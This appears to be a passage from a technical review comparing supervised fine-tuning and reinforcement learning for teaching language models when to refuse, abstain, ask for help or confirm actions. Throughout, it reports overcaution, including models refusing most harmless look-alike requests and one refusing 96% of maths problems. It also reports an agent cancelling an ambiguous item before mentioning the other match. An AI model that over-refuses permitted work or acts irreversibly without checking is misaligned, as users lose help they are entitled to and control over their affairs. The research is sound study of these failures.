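With the same harmless examples, RL produced less over-refusal than SFT in every column. The difference was largest on requests that don't look dangerous. An SFT student broke down and refused 96% of school maths problems, and the drift penalty probably protected the RL students from this. The two methods over-refused at almost the same rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

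Part of RL's advantage came from a weaker overall tendency to refuse, since the RL students also let more harmful requests through. Better data reduced over-refusal about as much as switching from SFT to RL did. The SFT student trained on trigger-based examples refused an average of 29% of requests across the study's five harmless tests and let through 4% of harmful requests. The RL student trained on general examples refused 35% and let through 3%.

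The harmless examples have to stay close to the harmful ones. When the researchers built them from the looser rewrites, the SFT student's refusals of general requests rose from 21% to 60%. The researchers measured all these rates by searching replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method counts a garbled reply to a harmful request as a failure to refuse, and a useless reply to a harmless one as an answer.

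### Reasoning about a written policy

A model might rely less on triggers if it worked out why a request was harmful before responding. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to do this:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave this model prompts along with the relevant parts of a written safety policy, and collected the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model that could see the policy filtered them.
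3. It took the policy out of the prompts and trained the model on the filtered responses with SFT.
4. It trained the model further with RL, again using a reward model that could see the policy.

The second and third steps are a form of self-distillation, with the policy as the privileged context. Unlike a worked solution, which applies to one problem, a policy applies to every request of its kind, so the student can learn it rather than guess. Li and Gu instructed their teacher model to abstain when a question lacks information, and that instruction has the same advantage.

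OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more attempts to get round its safety training than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and also refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts. The finished models differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from SFT and how much from RL.

In later work, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds illustrative cases to the rules and applies RL to the model's own reasoning. It reports better safety and less over-refusal on XSTest, and concludes that varied cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a proposal to reduce over-refusal by mixing maths problems into the refusal data. Xue and colleagues' results with general instructions suggest that adding maths problems would do little to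 reduce refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### What students keep from their base model

Developers can also take the policy-based reasoning from someone else's model. *STAR-1* (2025) sorted about 41,000 instructions into eight categories of harm and gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, each instruction with the policy for its category. The finished dataset contains about 1,000 examples.

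In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) paired seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion, using the larger set of prompts. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts but didn't reliably produce safer students. Copying a weak teacher could also greatly reduce a student's general ability, as when the 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after copying a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

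The students' safety was also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many students that had failed on a single attempt answered safely more than half the time.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the same model before training to find out where the unsafe answers came from. The two models' token probabilities and internal activity were more similar on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The students' unsafe answers were much like what they would have written before they learned to reason about safety.

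The researchers used this to build a filter that takes eight answers from the student and keeps the one on which the student's internal activity least resembles the original model's. The filter cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests. It still cut the rate by 22% to 48% after the students had also gone through RL, so RL had not removed the old behaviour either.

The comparison may partly detect refusals, because training added refusals with safety reasoning to these models. The filter also lowered scores on school maths by 8% and on exam questions by 11%. The main tests included no harmless requests that look dangerous, and a filter that prefers refusals would do badly on those.

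### SFT and RL on the same harmful requests

The STAR-1 data helps some student models more than others. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, an IBM model with a different design. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers are scored from 0 to 1 for safety, SFT raised the distilled model's score by 0.39 and Granite's by only 0.02.

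Jia and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek-derived student gained more because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. As evidence, they show that the text was more predictable to this student than to Granite. But Granite also started with a much higher score, and Qwen3-8B, which started at 0.73, gained 0.05 from the same data. Three models aren't enough to separate the effect of a familiar teacher from the effect of a low starting score.

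For comparison, the researchers trained students with RL on STAR-1's prompts without its answers, using a general-purpose reward model to score the students' responses. They also tried SFT on two other safety-reasoning datasets. AIR-Bench, the second test in the table, measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies.

| Training | DeepSeek-derived 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek-derived 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
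|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL has the highest score in every column, and Jia and colleagues report that RL also beat SFT on Granite in most categories of harm. Its lead over SFT on the same prompts is small, at 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of SFT dataset made a much bigger difference, up to 0.39 on AttaQ. RL looks steadier than SFT partly because the researchers ran it only on STAR-1's prompts, which also gave SFT its best results. RL might have done worse on SafeChain's prompts.

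The evidence for their similar claim about reasoning ability is again mixed. On difficult science questions, the DeepSeek-derived student scored 49.7% after RL and 47.5% after SFT on STAR-1, but Qwen3 scored 58.3% after RL and 59.8% after SFT.

The researchers also measured how uncertain the DeepSeek-derived student was about its next word when its reasoning contained a word such as "wait" or "hmm". On competition maths, the average uncertainty was 3.12 bits before training, 3.00 after RL and 2.73 after SFT. On harmful requests, it fell from 0.24 bits to 0.09 after RL and 0.12 after SFT. RL therefore preserved more of the student's tendency to consider alternatives in maths, while making it more certain about harmful requests.

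None of these results show whether the RL students had good judgement. Both safety tests consist of harmful requests, so neither can measure over-refusal. The maths and science results rule out a student that refuses everything, but those questions contain little that could trigger a refusal.

### When RL refuses more than SFT

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did test harmless requests in *DeShortcut-Align*, and at first sight their results point the opposite way. They trained the same DeepSeek-derived 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The SFT student refused 48.7% of them, while students trained with two RL algorithms, GRPO and the older proximal policy optimization (PPO), refused 74.3% and 79.3% respectively. These rates count answers with an unnecessary safety warning as refusals.

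The result doesn't hold for the other two main models in the study. The last two columns of the table show the effect of the researchers' own method, which adds harmless examples and a second training loss.

| Student | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT with the method | GRPO with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 1.7% | 48.7% | 74.3% | 33.7% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 3.0% | 45.0% | 42.3% | 22.7% | 20.3% |
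| Qwen3 4B | 12.3% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 18.7% |

With standard training, the GRPO students resisted more than 99% of harmful requests in all three cases, while the SFT students resisted 90% to 95%. The GRPO students' maths, coding and exam scores fell by 1 to 4 points on average, compared with 6 to 7 points for the SFT students. In two of the three cases, the GRPO students also refused fewer harmless requests than the SFT students.

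The comparison isn't a clean test of the two methods, however, because the students trained on different prompts. The SFT students learned from 1,000 harmful prompts in STAR-1, while the RL students practised on 340 or 400 harmful prompts from other collections. One of those collections contains attempts to get round safety training, as do many of the test prompts. The researchers also chose prompts of moderate difficulty for RL.

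The standard versions appear to have trained only on harmful prompts. If so, an RL student can earn the full reward by refusing everything, because it is never penalised for refusing harmless requests. The researchers kept the version of each RL student that scored highest on held-out prompts from the same set, which would favour whichever version refused most.

The course of training fits this explanation. In the first 40 steps of RL, the reward rose quickly and the student came to depend on the chat template. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence weakened but over-refusal kept rising, which suggests that the student had begun to react to alarming words. After step 100, almost every response earned close to the maximum reward, so GRPO had few differences to learn from.

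Results varied widely within each approach when the researchers tested other published methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. A student trained with SFT on the STAR-1 dataset refused 35% of the harmless requests, and one trained with SFT on RealSafe-R1 refused 69%. A student trained with an RL recipe called TARS refused only 12%, but it also resisted only 79% of the harmful requests.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

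Liu and colleagues' method begins by finding the words that a refusal depends on. For each harmful training request, a program hides one token at a time and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_t^{(i)}}{p_t}\right|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the final refusal, which follows the reasoning. The student assigns the $t$-th token of the refusal a probability of $p_t$ when it sees the whole request, and $p_t^{(i)}$ when token $i$ of the request is hidden. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that uses the highest-scoring tokens. For example, a request to exploit a security flaw might become one about defending against it.

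Both SFT and RL can use these new requests. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer to each, and the student trains on 627 of these answers alongside the 1,000 refusals. For RL, a judge model rewards helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. The 4- and 7-billion-parameter students trained on 220 harmless and 400 harmful prompts. If each correct response earns 1, a student that refuses everything averages 0.65 on this mix, compared with 1 on harmful prompts alone, so the reward now favours distinguishing the two kinds of request.

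The method's other part is consistency training, which targets the dependence on the chat template. A program blocks the student's access to the template's markers and trains it to give the same safe response as before:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{blocked}}),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ for SFT. In RL, a similar term joins the usual objective, but only for responses that the judge has already scored as safe.

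The researchers tested each part separately on the 7-billion-parameter student. The last two columns show how many percentage points the student's resistance to harmful requests fell when the template was missing.

| Added to standard training | Over-refusal, SFT | Over-refusal, GRPO | Loss without template, SFT | Loss without template, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.7% | 74.3% | 12.8 | 6.5 |
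| Harmless look-alikes | 28.0% | 28.7% | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| Consistency training | 48.0% | 70.0% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Both | 33.7% | 31.0% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The harmless look-alikes account for the whole improvement in over-refusal, and they reduce the difference between imitation and reinforcement from 26 points to less than one. This is strong evidence that the high rates for standard RL came from the lack of harmless prompts rather than from RL itself. Consistency training made the students' refusals less dependent on the template but barely changed over-refusal, and slightly raised it when combined with the look-alikes.

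With look-alikes alone, the GRPO student resisted 98% of harmful requests and the SFT student resisted 86%, while their over-refusal rates were nearly the same. This favours RL, though the two students still trained on different harmful prompts.

Choosing the right tokens matters less than having harmless examples at all. With randomly chosen tokens, SFT still cut over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, although the student resisted 80% of harmful requests, fewer than with carefully chosen ones.

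A paired test shows most directly that the standard RL student barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful prompts and wrote a harmless counterpart to each that kept its alarming words. The standard GRPO student resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts and refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. By the definitions used here, its refusals were mostly surface form, because they followed the vocabulary rather than the harm. With the full method, the student resisted 98.0% of the harmful prompts but refused only 32.7% of their counterparts. The same procedure produced these counterparts and the student's harmless training examples, so this test is easier for it than requests from elsewhere. On FalseReject, the hardest of the independent sets, it refused 47%.

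## Deferral: asking, checking and handing over

A student that abstains can stop at "I don't know", but one that defers has to detect that information is missing, choose whom or what to consult, and then use the reply. Asking a question takes up the user's time, searching or looking more closely at a picture takes computation, and handing over the task leaves the user with the work.

A model also has to choose the kind of help that suits the problem. The phone-operating agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) has one action for asking the user about an unclear instruction, after which it continues, and another for handing back control at a critical screen, such as a payment or a deletion.

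### When help is worth its cost

Asking makes sense when the reply should improve the result by more than the question costs. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule from decision theory to language model agents. In symbols, the agent should ask a question if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] > c,$$

where $y$ is the reply, $U(a)$ the value of taking action $a$, and $c$ the cost of the question. The first term is the expected result of acting after the reply, and the second is the result of acting now.

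*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping task in which a customer asks about "that jacket" when several are on display. The assistant scores 1 for picking the right jacket and −1 for a wrong one, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two jackets, a guess scores 0 on average. Asking about the brand first scores 0.9 if the brands differ, but an average of −0.1 if they are the same, because the assistant still has to guess. With four jackets, a guess scores −0.5 on average, while asking two questions that each halve the list scores 0.8.

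For handing over a decision, the rule becomes a threshold. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), an error costs $c_w$, a handover costs $c_\ell$, and the person who takes over is always right. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least

$$1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If an error is penalized four times as heavily as a handover and the person is always right, the threshold is 75%. If the person is right only 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 65%, because the handover may also end in an error. Unlike the threshold for abstaining, which depends only on the rewards, this one also depends on how often the person is right.

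DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in each type of case. The accuracy at which models switched from handing over the decision to acting ranged from about 53% to more than 90%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written-out calculations. Each used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected loss from an error, then compared it with the loss from handing over. The model made the right choice essentially every time, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. Imitation can therefore teach the decision rule, but the model still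 needs a good estimate of its chance of being right.

### A zoom tool that students stop using

Deferral to a tool is easy to lose in distillation. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about small details in pictures, such as the letters on a distant sign. Developers often train these models by self-distillation, giving the teacher, but not the student, an enlarged view of the relevant part of the picture. That part made up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Like the teacher in the lighthouse game, this teacher never demonstrates a search.

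The researchers tested four published student models with 4 billion parameters. The original model called its zoom tool on every question, but the students did so on only 7% to 59%. The students also agreed with false claims about pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model, and abstained far less often when the researchers masked the relevant part of a picture. They had learned to answer as if they had looked at that part, though they could still find the right place when made to zoom.

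Dai and colleagues split the training loss into two parts to show why closer imitation can't solve this. Let $T$ be the teacher's probabilities, $\bar{T}$ their average over all the pictures the student can't tell apart, and $p$ the student's probabilities. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(T \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(T \,\|\, \bar{T}) + \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(\bar{T} \,\|\, p).$$

Training on the teacher's answers can reduce only the second part of the loss. Suppose a distant truck is red in one picture and blue in another, and the two look the same to the student. The teacher is certain of the colour each time. The student's best prediction is 50% for each colour, which leaves a loss of 0.69 however long it trains, but zooming in to see the colour removes that loss.

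Their method, LEAP, trains three decisions separately:

- **When to look.** The student answers each question several times without zooming. Training makes a zoom more likely on questions where it fails more often than its current behaviour predicts, and less likely on the others.
- **Where to look.** The student earns a reward for the overlap between the region it selects and the region shown to the teacher.
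- **What to answer.** The student learns this by distillation, from the difference between the teacher's predictions with the enlarged view and with a blank picture.

A program can check the first two against an answer key and a box drawn on the picture, so neither depends on a teacher's judgement. The signal for when to look also comes from the student's own failures, like the "I don't know" labels in R-Tuning.

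The table shows what each part contributed. The last column is the AUROC for predicting the student's errors from its probability of zooming, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training | Questions on which it zoomed | Prediction of its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.56 |
| Ordinary distillation | 48% | 0.44 |
| Contrastive distillation | 13% | 0.39 |
| Contrastive, with "where" | 33% | 0.38 |
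| Contrastive, with "when" | 2% | 0.57 |
| Contrastive, with both (LEAP) | 87% | 0.62 |

After distillation alone, the students were less likely to zoom on the questions they would get wrong. Training on when to look corrected which questions they were more likely to zoom on, but not how often they zoomed, because it only ranks questions by need. Frequent zooming isn't good judgement in itself, so the 0.62 is a better measure of judgement than the original model's 100%, though 0.62 is only moderately above chance.

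The reward has to depend on the zoom itself. When the researchers rewarded right answers instead of overlap, 43% of zooms found the relevant part, compared with 75% when they did not reward location at all. The whole picture stayed visible, so the student could still answer correctly and earn the reward after a useless zoom.

LEAP averaged 82.2% on six tests, compared with 76.8% for a standard distilled student and 80.5% for the best earlier student. It also raised accuracy on satellite and aerial images from 41% to 50%, without training on any. But the LEAP student still agreed with false claims 10 points more often than the original model. Although it was trained to look, its abstention rate on masked pictures, where looking couldn't help, was 35.5 points lower than the original model's.

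Another remedy is to limit what the teacher can act on. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give the example of a teacher that sees all the squares around it, and so never needs to turn, while its student sees only the three squares ahead. They train the teacher to act only on information the student can also see, so it must also learn to turn. In their simulated tasks, this greatly reduced the imitation gap.

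### Learning when to fall back

Reinforcement learning (RL) can teach a model to use a fallback without a teacher to imitate, but the training can fail. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a fallback earns $c$, a value between 0 and 1. The fallback might be abstaining, undoing changes or passing the task to another model. An attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above $c$, which follows from the rule for abstaining.

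The researchers first trained a small network to walk through mazes. It could try to reach the goal within 50 steps or take a clear passage to a safe square, which earned a reward of $c$. With $c = 0.4$, networks trained with two standard RL algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, soon went to the safe square every time. The researchers also tested other values with RLOO. At 0.1, the network stopped going to the safe square. At 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every value tested from 0.3 up, it always went to the safe square.

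The cause is the same weak gradient that makes rare confidence statements hard to reinforce. Suppose the network falls back 99% of the time and succeeds 1% of the time. With $c = 0.4$, the gradient towards success is about 0.006. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The gradient is then about 0.59, a hundred times larger, although the network still needs an occasional success to learn from. In the mazes, this objective led to more successes and fewer errors than the alternatives.

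The new objective also changes the ideal behaviour on hard problems. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ below $c$, the ideal student attempts the problem a fraction $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of the time rather than never. With $c = 0.8$ and a 10% chance of success, it still tries 22% of the time.

For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a sentence in each prompt that set the level of caution, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME competition problems, the most cautious sentence cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 points. That is a very good trade, although at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained using RLOO with $c = 0.4$ again ended up always abstaining, while the new method produced a model that answered 21% of the training problems correctly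 and abstained on 58%.

The sentence also worked outside mathematics. On 20 datasets from *AbstentionBench*, the average F1 score, which combines abstention precision and recall, rose from 0.47 with a mildly cautious sentence to 0.68 with the most cautious one. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.59. About 45% of the questions called for abstention, so a model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled set. The caution therefore carried over, but the scores are only weak evidence that the model abstained on the right questions.

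The same approach worked for a series of irreversible choices. In the game Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, falling back meant surviving to the last turn without finishing the board. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on games of eight turns and tested it on games of twelve. With $c = 0.5$, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine or made another fatal error in 6.0%. Without a reward for falling back, it won 67.4% and made fatal errors in 17.0%, mostly late in the game, when gambling was the only way left to earn a reward. A model trained using RLOO with the same fallback reward won no games and lost none.

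Arora and colleagues did not train any students by imitation, so their results compare RL objectives with one another.

### Learning to ask the user

Three studies from 2025 used both SFT and RL to train the same starting model to ask for help, but each also varied something besides the training method.

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a simulated household robot that had to fetch "the cup" when there were several. For SFT, a program explored each home, and a language model that had been told which cup was wanted wrote the questions. For RL, another language model with the same information gave the reward. The table shows results in unfamiliar homes. The new tasks needed more questions than those in training.

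| Training | Familiar tasks completed | New tasks completed | Questions per question needed, familiar tasks | Questions per question needed, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| RL, reward for completion only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| RL, reward for steps towards the goal | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| RL, reward also for useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

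RL did much better than SFT when the reward covered the questions themselves, and worse when it didn't. The best RL student asked more than twice as many questions as it needed. On a score that penalises unnecessary questions, its lead on new tasks shrank, with scores of 32.4 against 26.1. The SFT student asked too few questions on those tasks, perhaps because its training examples had required fewer.

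Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, removed the procedure and the required format from a set of professional writing tasks. Their student could ask a simulated user up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the document. The documents scored 0.50 out of 1 when the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked the questions, 0.46 after SFT and 0.65 after RL. The SFT examples were conversations invented by a language model that could see the missing information. RL rewarded any question whose answer drew on that information, with no penalty for asking. Every task was missing something, so the experiment measures whether the student asks good questions but not whether it can tell when to ask.

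Khebour and Krishnaswamy explain why SFT may struggle with that choice. In the jacket task, a wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one, and a needless question loses 0.1 points. SFT has no term for this difference and treats both as departures from the example. If the penalty for questions increased, a developer would have to write new examples for SFT but could just change the penalty in RL's reward.

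In practice, developers often combine the methods. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) uses SFT to teach a model how to ask and RL to teach it when a question is necessary. Khebour and Krishnaswamy have a frozen SFT model write both a question and an answer, and use RL to train a small additional component that chooses between them. They report that this setup asks the right number of questions more consistently than students trained with GRPO.

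Some evidence suggests that restraint carries over to unfamiliar questions. The RL student in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) learned to ask for clarification when questions about tables of data were ambiguous. On two unfamiliar sets of general-knowledge questions, it asked for clarification only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, and its direct answers were about as accurate as the original model's. These low rates suggest that it didn't ask indiscriminately, but they don't show whether it asked when it should have.

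### Confirming before an irreversible action

An agent can notice an ambiguity and still go ahead. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in which more than one item matches a user's request to cancel something. In one version, in 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B acted, its final message mentioned the other match after the cancellation had gone through.

In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to operate a phone and to check with the user before steps such as payments, file deletions and logins. They used 975 examples that called for the user's help and 3,000 that didn't. They used 190 new instructions to test SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL.

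| Training | Correct, well-timed requests for help | Tasks completed | User satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.10 |
| SFT | 27.9% | 2.2% | 1.45 |
| RL | 5.3% | 5.8% | 1.45 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.6% | 7.9% | 2.25 |

RL alone barely taught the model to ask, probably because the model almost never asked to begin with. SFT got the model to start asking, but Ai and colleagues found that it often asked for confirmation unnecessarily. Adding RL nearly doubled the rate of well-timed requests and, they say, also reduced the unnecessary ones.

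They don't give a rate for needless requests, however, and they wrote all the test instructions to require the user's involvement. The RL reward also came from human labels. It was given for choosing the same action as the annotator, so it didn't measure the harm of an interruption or an unwanted payment. Even the best student completed fewer than one task in twelve, so these results are weak evidence about a capable agent.

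Developers can also put the confirmation step outside the model. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a guard that checks every action before the agent carries it out. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The guard asks the user to approve actions that are always irreversible and allows those that never are. For actions that are possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether to ask the user.

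## Whether reinforcement or its training data explains the difference

Replacing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) usually changes at least four things at once:

- **Whose outputs the student trains on.** SFT typically uses answers from a teacher or a dataset, while RL uses answers the student has just written.
- **How detailed the feedback is.** SFT gives a target for every token, and RL usually gives one score for a whole answer.
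- **How varied the data are.** An SFT student often sees one answer to each question, while an RL student may make eight or more attempts at it.
- **What the target rewards.** A teacher's answers and a scoring rule can imply different thresholds for abstaining.

Earlier experiments show that the data and the reward can matter more than the training method. Wei and colleagues' RL students kept abstaining under some rewards but not others. In Liu and colleagues' work, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data almost eliminated the difference in over-refusal between SFT and RL.

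### How much of RL is SFT on fresh data

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study RL that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove that the RL loss in each round is the same as the SFT loss on the right answers the student wrote in that round.

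Similar algebra covers abstention. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, so rewards of 1, −1 and 0 for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are equivalent to rewards of 2, 0 and 1. On average, an RL update with this rule is SFT on the student's own latest responses, with right answers counted twice, abstentions once and wrong answers not at all. (GRPO's reward scaling makes it depart from this somewhat.)

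The main difference is that reinforcement learning (RL) keeps producing new data. Wang and colleagues attribute its advantage to exploration, because an improving student finds correct solutions that its original training data lacked. Their evidence comes from a one-layer network that plans routes through graphs, including one that represents a block-stacking puzzle. A drawback they found is that the student's correct solutions became less varied during RL, even after it had stopped making mistakes on the training problems.

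### A new rule for a familiar game

The best-known evidence that RL generalises better comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on a card game in which it had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, and on a navigation task in which it had to follow directions through city streets.

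The researchers then changed one rule in each task and stated the new rule in the prompt. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 during training but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the student had learned to give compass directions such as "northeast" but now had to give relative ones such as "slightly right". The table shows the share of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

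| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved performance in all four cases, by 3 to 11 points, and SFT reduced it in all four. In navigation, most of the difference between the methods comes from SFT's sharp drop in performance rather than RL's gains.

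The RL students started with SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of their answers. RL also let the student revise an answer after feedback from a checking program, and allowing more revisions improved generalisation. Some of RL's advantage may therefore come from practice at revising.

A score of 1.3% is far worse than guessing among a handful of directions, which suggests that the SFT student was still giving compass directions regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

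### Students that ignore the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained students with SFT to give the moves as "up", "down", "left" and "right". On prompts that required the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the students' success rate rose briefly and then fell to almost zero as training continued.

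The researchers then set up a fake version of the test, in which the prompt still specified numbers but the program accepted only the original words. Students did about as well as they had on the familiar task. They could still solve the puzzle, but they had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that had never changed in training.

The remedy was to vary the words for the four directions. For each training example, a program picked four random words and explained in the prompt which direction each one stood for. This greatly improved performance with unfamiliar commands and kept performance on the original task high. Success on the fake test fell sharply, as it should for a student that follows the prompt. Keeping the student close to its starting model also helped, but less.

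Varied prompts alone did not prepare SFT students for harder puzzles, such as a larger grid with two boxes. They also needed worked reasoning to copy. With both, they matched or beat the RL students in the comparison. However, the reasoning came from a model that had been trained with RL on each task, and a filter kept only its correct solutions. SFT could pass on what that model had learned through RL, but the experiment doesn't show that students could have learned it through SFT without RL.

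Training with fixed prompts can also limit the caution a model learns through RL. The student that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained with RL stopped abstaining correctly when the instruction about saying "I don't know" was removed from its prompts. Varying the instruction might have prevented this, but changing the training method would not necessarily have helped.

### Matching the amount of data

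Comparisons between SFT and RL often use the same questions but very different numbers of answers. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem produced smaller gains, whether the solutions came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B.

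The RL student had made eight attempts at each problem, so the researchers built larger SFT datasets to match.

| What the SFT data matched | Examples | Other reasoning tasks, compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | About 15,000 | Worse |
| Correct attempts during RL | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| All attempts during RL | About 138,000 | About equal |
| All attempts, with a 90:10 mix of sources | About 138,000 | Better |

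In the last row, 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained student and 10% from Qwen3-14B. This is good evidence that the SFT loss doesn't prevent generalisation. But the best data came mostly from a student that had already gone through RL, so the result doesn't make RL unnecessary.

Some of the original difference may also come from how the answers were formatted. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, the RL student scored 45.7% and the student trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't extract most of that student's answers.

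Matching the total number of attempts meant including about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers. This slightly improved reasoning, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps were right. Copying wrong answers would be a bad way to teach caution about facts, because an invented name for the library's architect contains no useful intermediate steps, and a student that copies it learns to invent names.

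### Rare methods and the theorem

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare methods for solving problems. Another model labelled the solutions and identified 138 methods, a few common and many rare. On two general exams, students trained on larger datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

They also prove a result for a simplified model. Each training question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer has its own clue in the question. A test question contains only one of those clues, so only one answer is right. Let $p_k$ be the share of the SFT examples for that question that use answer $k$. For large $K$, the theorem gives these results:

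- The RL student's error is at most on the order of $1/K^3$, whichever clues appear in the test.
- The SFT student's error is equally small if the test uses only answers with $p_k \geq 1/\log K$.
- The SFT student is right at most half the time if the test uses only answers with $p_k \leq 1/K$.

With 1,000 possible answers, these thresholds are about 14.5% and 0.1%. The shares add up to 100%, so at most six answers can exceed the higher threshold. The theorem therefore guarantees good SFT performance on only a few common methods, and it doesn't cover those between the two thresholds.

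The proof relies on strong simplifications. The model has one layer of attention and learns only which clues to attend to, because its fixed output layer already connects each clue to the right answer. Training takes a single step, starting with the model attending to everything equally. RL follows the exact average reward, so it doesn't have to find good answers by sampling.

That last simplification matters for caution because RL has few abstentions to reinforce when a real student almost never abstains. The theorem's guarantee for RL also covers only clues that appeared in the training questions.

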